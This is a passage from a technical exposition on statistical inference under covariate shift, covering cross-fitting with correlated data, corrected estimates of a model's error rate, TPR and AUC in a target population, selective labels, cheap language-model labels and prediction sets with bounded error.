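| Separate clusters, such as households | Keep each cluster in one fold | Very little if there are many small clusters |
| Two overlapping kinds of cluster, such as firms and markets | Hold out a block of both, and train on observations that share neither | Trains on 64% of the data with five groups of each |
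| Observations over time | Hold out a stretch of time, and leave a gap on either side | With five stretches and a gap of one whole stretch, trains on 40% to 60% |
| Network | Drop training units that are related to held-out ones | Grows with the number of connections, and may leave too few units |

Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the Use of Cross-Fitting in Causal Machine Learning with Correlated Units*, argue that these designs are usually unnecessary. They say many researchers confuse cross-fitting with cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates a model's prediction error, and correlation between folds biases that estimate. Cross-fitting only has to make the fitting noise negligible, which it can do even if the folds are correlated.

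Their bound on its variance depends on the number of correlated pairs. If each of n units is correlated with at most c others, at most cn of the roughly n²/2 pairs are correlated. The variance of the fitting noise is then at most a constant multiple of c times the squared fitting error, divided by n. Correlation increases this bound by a constant factor, and the noise still vanishes relative to the standard error if the fitted functions converge to the truth. Their theorem still requires the mean squared fitting error to shrink faster than 1/√n when the standard error shrinks at the usual rate. Cross-fitting on independent data needs no minimum rate for this part of the error, so using random folds on correlated data requires a more accurate learner. The theorem also assumes that no units are perfectly correlated, so it doesn't cover the duplicated records.

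They compared random folds with a specialised design in three simulations of 500 data sets each, all estimating treatment effects:

- **Two-way clusters.** Holding out blocks gave much more bias and variance than random folds in small samples, and the difference disappeared as the samples grew.
- **Network.** Dropping related units increased the variance considerably, even though the network was sparse, with about three connections per unit.
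- **Time series.** Leaving gaps made almost no difference. Each observation depended only on the four before it, so few pairs were correlated.

In these simulations, the specialised designs lost more by discarding data than they gained by preventing leakage. This is good evidence for using random folds with networks and two-way clusters, where removing every link between folds discards a lot of data. The evidence is weaker for ordinary clusters, where keeping each cluster in one fold discards almost none.

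Covariate shift adds a reason to keep each cluster within a single fold. The treatment-effect simulations averaged over the same units that supplied the outcomes, while a shifted target often consists of entirely different clusters. Suppose a learner can identify a hospital from its patients' postcodes and moves each prediction 30% of the way toward the outcomes of other patients there. With random folds, this shrinks the held-out residuals by about 30%, since the training data include patients from the same hospitals. The target hospitals are new to the model, so their predictions do not improve. The correction is then about 30% too small, as it was when each person's own outcome counted towards their prediction. If whole hospitals are held out, the correction, like the target, uses hospitals absent from the training data.

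Balkus and colleagues also name an exception for time series. For some targets, it makes no sense to use the future to predict the past, so the training data should come only from periods before the ones being predicted.

Whatever the fold design, the variance formula has to allow for the correlation. For clustered data, the analyst adds up the centred weighted residuals within each cluster, squares each total, sums the squares and divides by n². If clusters have 20 members whose weighted residuals have a correlation of 0.05, the labelled part of the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what the formula for independent data gives. Ignoring the correlation makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4, and the 95% interval then covers the true value about 84% of the time.

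## Intervals for a model's accuracy, error rates and AUC in the target population

A hospital considering a diagnostic model wants to know how often the model will be wrong about its own patients. The hospital has their records but no confirmed diagnoses, and the developer tested the model on patients elsewhere. The error rate is the model's average loss over the target population, here the hospital's patients, so the corrected estimate applies with the loss in place of the outcome.

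### The loss as the outcome

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is for one case. It can be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome. L is the deployed model's loss on a case, and μ_L(x) is the average loss among cases with covariates x. The target risk, E_Q[μ_L(Z)], is the quantity to estimate.

The average loss μ_L now takes the place of the outcome regression. The analyst fits a function f_L to the losses observed in the source and computes

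(1/N) Σ f_L(Z_i) + (1/n) Σ v(X_j)(L_j − f_L(X_j)).

The deployed model affects the estimate only through its losses, so it can be a black box. A separate model, f_L, predicts those losses from the covariates, and the product condition applies to the errors of f_L and v.

The average loss at given covariates must be the same in both populations. For a yes-or-no outcome, equal outcome rates at given covariates are enough. For squared loss on a numerical outcome, both the mean and the variance of the outcome at given covariates must match, so it is safer to assume that its whole distribution is the same.

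In the two-group example, suppose the deployed model answers "yes" whenever its predicted probability is at least 0.5. It then answers "yes" for everyone and is right exactly when the outcome is 1, so the earlier calculations give its accuracy: 84% in the source, and in the target 80% when estimated from the model's probabilities and 75% after the correction.

The source cases must be new to the deployed model. If the model was trained on them, its losses L_j on those cases are too small, and cross-fitting f_L and v does not correct this because the bias is in the L_j themselves. For example, a model that interpolates its training data would appear to have an error rate of zero.

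### When past decisions determine whose outcomes are known

Outcomes are often missing in the source data too, because earlier decisions determine which ones are observed. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns a patient's troponin level only if a doctor orders the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study it together with covariate shift. They assume that, among source cases with the same covariates, whether a case is labeled is unrelated to its outcome, and that source cases with any given covariates have a real chance of being labeled.

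Each labelled case gets the weight w(x)/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that a source case with covariates x has a label, and the correction still divides by the full source sample size. Suppose doctors in the two-group example test half of group A and a quarter of group B. Of 1,000 source patients, 400 from group A and 50 from group B then have labels. Their weights are 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 and 2.5/0.25 = 10, respectively. The table shows what a normalised weighted average of the labelled cases converges to.

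| What the analyst corrects for | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% |
| Selective labels only | 84% |
| Covariate shift only | 80% |
| Both | 75% |

The analyst can combine the two corrections into a single shift weight by treating the 450 labelled patients as the source sample. These patients are 89% group A and 11% group B, so the weights are 0.56 and 4.5, which also give 75%. Unlabelled source patients can help in fitting the weights but do not appear in the corrected estimate. Selective testing makes the estimate less precise, mostly because only 50 labelled patients represent half of the target. With the true outcome rates, the standard error is 0.035, compared with 0.018 if all 1,000 patients had labels.

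Ulichney and Coston prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the product of two errors, one in the loss regression and one in the fitted probabilities behind the weights, shrinks faster than the standard error. They tested the estimate on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They took a prediction rule trained at one hospital and evaluated it for three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they kept the real covariates but simulated the outcomes and the testing decisions, so they knew the true target risk. They made older patients, who had a higher risk, progressively less likely to have a label.

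The corrected estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals. Adjusting only for covariate shift overstated the risk, increasingly so as testing depended more on age. Adjusting only for selective labels was roughly unbiased only when the source and target hospital were the same. The differences in root mean squared error were less clear. At two hospitals, one of the single adjustments did about as well as the corrected estimate, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. These results do not directly show how often a 95% interval contains the target risk.

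The second experiment used real outcomes and real testing decisions. The model predicted four abnormal laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. A patient had a label only if a doctor ordered the test within the first 12 or 24 hours. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, the unadjusted source risk and the estimate that adjusted only for selective labels were far below the corrected estimate at two of the hospitals. Elsewhere the methods often agreed. The disagreements show that the choice of method matters, but the true risks are unknown, so the experiment can't show which estimate is right.

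The assumption about testing is also doubtful here. Doctors may order a test because a patient looks unwell in a way that the recorded covariates do not capture. In simulations where a hidden variable affected both testing and outcomes, every method, including the corrected estimate, became more biased as that variable's influence grew. All of them also became more biased when the relationship between covariates and outcome differed between source and target.

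### Error rates and thresholds

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives, and one is often more serious than the other. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that a model flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it flags. Most models produce a score and flag the cases above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half.

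A model's accuracy, error rates and AUC can change under covariate shift even when the outcome rate in each group stays the same. The table uses the two-group example with a threshold of 0.8, so the model flags only group A.

| Measure | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 86% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The model misses far more positives in the target population because more of the positives there are in group B, yet the AUC rises slightly. A developer's AUC therefore does not show how a threshold will perform in another population.

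For a fixed score, estimating these rates requires little that is new. The target TPR is a ratio of two target averages,

TPR = E_Q[μ(Z) × flag(Z)] / E_Q[μ(Z)],

where flag(z) is 1 if the model flags a case with covariates z and 0 otherwise. The analyst computes a corrected estimate of each average and divides. The standard error has to allow for the two estimates sharing the same residuals.

### A score learned from cheap labels

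Shi and colleagues study a harder case, in which the score has to be estimated. Reliable outcomes, called gold labels, are often scarce because they need an expert or a long follow-up, while labels from a rule or a language model are plentiful. The analyst learns a score from the plentiful labels and wants to estimate its error rates against the gold outcome in a target population that has neither kind of label.

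The data are a small sample with gold labels, a larger one with cheap labels, and a target sample with covariates only. Each labelled sample has its own covariate shift relative to the target and needs its own weights. The relationship between covariates and the gold outcome must be the same in the gold sample and the target. The cheap labels need no such assumption, because the score s(x) is defined as the share of cheap labels equal to 1 at covariates x in the population those labels came from.

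The usual correction with gold-label residuals removes the error in the outcome regression but treats the flags as given. The fitted score ŝ only approximates s, so it flags some people whom s would not. Suppose true scores in the target are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and half of all people are positive, as are half of those near the threshold. If ŝ is 0.02 too high for everyone, it wrongly flags the 2% of people with true scores between 0.48 and 0.50. This raises the numerator of the TPR by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and the TPR itself by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02.

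The gold-label correction does not detect this, because the outcome regression can be exactly right for everyone. The bias is proportional to the score's error, not to a product of two errors, so it shrinks too slowly for a valid interval unless the score converges unusually fast. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, the TPR estimate typically had a standard deviation of about 0.02 with 1,000 gold labels. A bias of 0.02 would then be one standard error, which would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to 83%.

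### The local correction near the threshold

Only people whose scores are close to the threshold can be on the wrong side of it. The repair therefore uses cheap-label residuals, S − ŝ(X), where S is the cheap label, and counts only those near the threshold c. A kernel K_h does the counting. It is a bump of width h that gives weight to cases with fitted scores near c and almost none to the rest. With w_c for the shift weight of the cheap-label sample and n_c for its size, the added term is

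(1/n_c) Σ w_c(X_j) μ(X_j) K_h(c − ŝ(X_j)) (S_j − ŝ(X_j)),

with fitted functions in place of w_c and μ.

At given covariates, S averages to the true score s, so the residual averages to s − ŝ, which is −0.02 in the example. Take a flat bump of height 5 that covers scores within 0.1 of the threshold. It contains 20% of cases, and each contributes 5 × 0.5 × (−0.02) = −0.05 on average. The term is therefore 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, which cancels the error in the top of the ratio. (The theory requires a smooth bump, but the arithmetic is similar.)

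The full estimate is the sum of the plug-in average, the gold-label correction and this local term, divided by the corrected estimate of the overall positive rate. Cross-fitting every function with five folds takes 20 rounds of training, because each fold needs an outcome regression, a score and two sets of weights.

The variance has a separate term for each sample. The term from the cheap labels is of order 1/(n_c h) rather than 1/n_c, because only cases near the threshold contribute. With 4,000 cheap labels and a width h of 0.126, n_c h is about 500. Having many cheap labels therefore does not by itself justify treating the score as known.

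This breakdown can guide data collection. In one simulated design with 1,000 gold labels, 4,000 cheap labels and 20,000 target cases, the standard deviation of the TPR estimate was 0.021. Cutting the cheap labels to 1,000 raised it to 0.030, and cutting the gold labels to 250 raised it to 0.035. Doubling the target sample made almost no difference.

The interval for the TPR is valid in large samples under these conditions:

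- **Overlap.** Both sets of shift weights are bounded.
- **Product condition.** It must hold for the outcome regression and the gold sample's weights.
- **Accuracy of the score.** The largest error of the fitted score must be small compared with h, and its mean squared error must be small compared with the standard error.
- **Width of the bump.** The width h shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that the number of cheap labels near the threshold keeps growing.
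- **Smoothness at the threshold.** The scores must not pile up at c, and the analyst must choose c in advance.

The accuracy condition is stricter than for an ordinary average. If the three samples are of similar size and h shrinks like n^(−1/4), it is enough that the errors of all the fitted functions shrink faster than n^(−3/8). Ignoring constants, that rate is about 0.03 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.1 for the usual n^(−1/4) rule. Very accurate weights cannot make up for a poor score, because part of the remaining bias is the square of the score's error.

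The AUC is easier to estimate. It averages over all pairs of cases, so a small error in the score changes the order of only a few pairs at each score level, and the whole cheap-label sample helps correct the error. The variance from the cheap labels is then of the usual order, 1/n_c.

### How often the intervals contained the true value

Shi and colleagues simulated 500 data sets for each of two designs, with 20 covariates, 4,000 gold labels, 16,000 cheap labels and 80,000 target cases. They estimated the weights from the data. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, with both figures where the designs differ.

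| Estimate | TPR at threshold 0.5 | TPR where the FPR is 10% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 26%, 30% | 11%, 14% | 10% |
| Gold-label correction only | 90%, 80% | 94%, 93% | 94%, 91% |
| Cheap-label correction only | 94% | 62%, 78% | 30%, 69% |
| Both corrections | 96%, 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Both, with the true functions known | 96%, 95% | 93%, 94% | 95%, 94% |

Before rounding, coverage ranged from 10.0% to 29.6% for the plug-in and from 92.6% to 95.6% with both corrections. The plug-in's coverage was low almost entirely because its standard errors were too small. Its bias was under 0.3 percentage points, but for the TPR its average standard error was 0.002, while the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.01. As in the two-group example, the standard error reflected only the variation among the target cases. Bias was small because the learners had the correct features, so this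 experiment mainly tests whether the standard error includes every source of uncertainty.

The sample sizes were also a favourable choice. In an earlier run with a quarter as much data, coverage for the TPR at a 10% FPR was 90% in one design. The researchers then tried 93 configurations, chose one, and ran it again on fresh simulated data to produce the table. Using fresh data guards against picking a lucky result, but it does not show that smaller samples would do as well.

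Coverage was much lower in some other settings:

- **Low thresholds.** For the FPR at a threshold of 0.2, coverage fell to 66% with only 1,000 cheap labels, and to 58% with the widest bump, even with the correct features.
- **Wide bumps.** Quadrupling h at a threshold of 0.5 reduced the spread of the TPR estimates by about a quarter, but the estimated standard errors fell by 29% to 36%. Coverage with the widest bump was 92% in one design and 86% in the other.
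- **Boosted trees.** Coverage was 29% to 62% at a threshold of 0.2, 77% to 89% at 0.5, and 79% to 92% for the AUC.
- **A penalised regression on 230 candidate features.** Coverage was 92% to 95% for the AUC and at a threshold of 0.5, but 82% to 85% at 0.2.

The boosted-tree results matter most in practice because an analyst rarely knows the correct features. Shi and colleagues attribute these results to errors in the fitted functions that were still too large at these sample sizes. All these runs used cross-fitting.

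### Chatbot preferences and census incomes

In two studies with real data, the target outcomes were hidden until the analysis was complete. The first used Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The gold label is the person's choice, and the cheap label is the verdict of a panel of six language models. The score predicts the panel's verdict from the text and some descriptive features. The gold, cheap and target samples came from three successive periods between April and June 2023, so the shift between them was natural.

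The other study used 2019 census survey records from California. The gold label was whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the cheap label was Gemini 3.5 Flash's prediction of this. To create the shift, the study drew mostly people over 45 into the gold sample and mostly younger people into the cheap-label sample.

| | Chatbot Arena | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 2,816 | 447 |
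| Effective sample size of the gold labels | 428 | 333 |
| Cheap labels | 3,590 | 552 |
| Target cases | 1,499 | 186,193 |
| AUC, plug-in | 0.796 | 0.707 |
| AUC, gold-label correction only | 0.825 | 0.838 |
| AUC, both corrections | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| 95% interval | 0.814 to 0.881 | 0.822 to 0.911 |
| AUC of the fitted scores against the revealed outcomes | 0.810 to 0.812 | 0.855 |

In the Chatbot Arena study, the revealed AUC values fall just below the interval, but they are for different scores, so this does not necessarily mean that the interval missed its target. The interval is for the AUC of the score that an unlimited supply of cheap labels would produce. The revealed values are for scores fitted to at most 3,590 labels, and noise in a fitted score usually makes its ranking slightly worse, which lowers its AUC. Even if the scores were the same, one data set could not measure coverage.

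The revealed outcomes support the broader finding that a score learned from AI verdicts still predicted human preferences in the later period, with an AUC of about 0.8. They do not show that the corrections helped, since the plug-in estimate of 0.796 was closer to the revealed values than the fully corrected 0.848. The gap could be due to noise in the fitted scores, changes in human preferences between periods, or heavy weights on the early gold labels (one early comparison had a weight of 55). The target was also a selected group, limited to comparisons between chatbot families that appeared in all three periods, about half of the later data.

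In the census study, the corrections moved the estimate from 0.707 to 0.866, closer to the revealed value of 0.855. The weights were much less extreme, with a maximum below 5. When the analysis was repeated with five other learners for the score, the fully corrected estimate was closer to the revealed value than the estimate with only the gold-label correction in four of the five. Intervals at a threshold were much wider than for the AUC. At a 10% FPR, the estimated TPR was 0.585, with an interval from 0.458 to 0.713. This interval was wide because only 87 cheap-label cases had scores near the threshold.

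### Prediction sets with a bounded error rate

A prediction set for a new case also has an error rate in the target population, which is the share of cases whose outcome falls outside the set. This rate is a target risk with a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the corrected estimate applies. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, use this estimate in their PredSet-1Step method.

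Each possible outcome has a score, such as the model's probability for it, and the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at least t. Lower values of t give larger sets. For each candidate t, the analyst adds 1.645 standard errors to the cross-fitted corrected estimate of the error rate, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound. The analyst then picks the largest t for which this bound and the bounds at all lower candidates are below the permitted error rate.

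Suppose the permitted rate is 20% in the two-group example, where the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B. The bounds in the table assume that the weights are known and that the estimated error rates equal the true ones.

| t | Set for group A | Set for group B | Error rate in source | Error rate in target | Upper bound for target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | yes | 16% | 25% | 28% |
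| 0.2 | yes | yes, no | 8% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | yes, no | yes, no | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An analyst who ignored the shift would choose t = 0.5 because the upper bound for the source is about 18%. The corrected bound rules out t = 0.5 and leads to t = 0.2, because the model cannot determine the outcome in group B.

Testing many values of t does not require a stricter bound for each one. Because every lower candidate also has to pass, the method can choose a set with too high an error rate only if the bound was too low at the smallest t whose true error rate exceeds the limit. This single failure has a probability of about 5%, so with 95% confidence the chosen set's error rate in the target is at most 20%. Choosing t so that the estimate is below 20%, without the margin, gives smaller sets, but their true error rate would often be slightly above the limit.

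If the weights are known, other methods can provide this guarantee at every sample size. Qiu and colleagues prove that no method can do so usefully when the weights are unknown and the covariates are continuous. If a method guarantees an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence for every possible covariate shift, then almost every conceivable outcome must be in the prediction set for at least 85% of target cases. For example, a prediction set for someone's income would usually have to include a billion dollars.

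The proof relies on a theorem by Shah and Peters about testing conditional independence. Covariate shift means that the outcome is independent of the population, given the covariates. When the covariates are continuous, no test can reliably distinguish this, from a finite sample, from a case where the relationship between covariates and outcome differs in the target population. A method that is valid for every covariate shift must therefore also be valid when target outcomes could be almost anything.

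PredSet-1Step's guarantee instead holds for large samples. The shortfall in confidence is at most a constant times n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two functions' errors. This bound goes to zero exactly when the product condition holds, but it can shrink very slowly. If both errors are n^(−0.3), the bound is n^(−0.05), which at n = 10,000 is 0.63 before the constant, too large to be useful. Qiu and colleagues think the bound can be improved, and they report close to nominal performance in simulations and in data on HIV risk in South Africa. In those data, the source was urban and rural communities and the target was communities on the edges of cities, where HIV prevalence was very different.

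As with an ordinary interval, double robustness does not protect the sets if one fitted function converges to the wrong limit, because the upper bound can then be too low. The guarantee still holds if the analyst knows one of the functions exactly, for example when a survey design supplies the weights.
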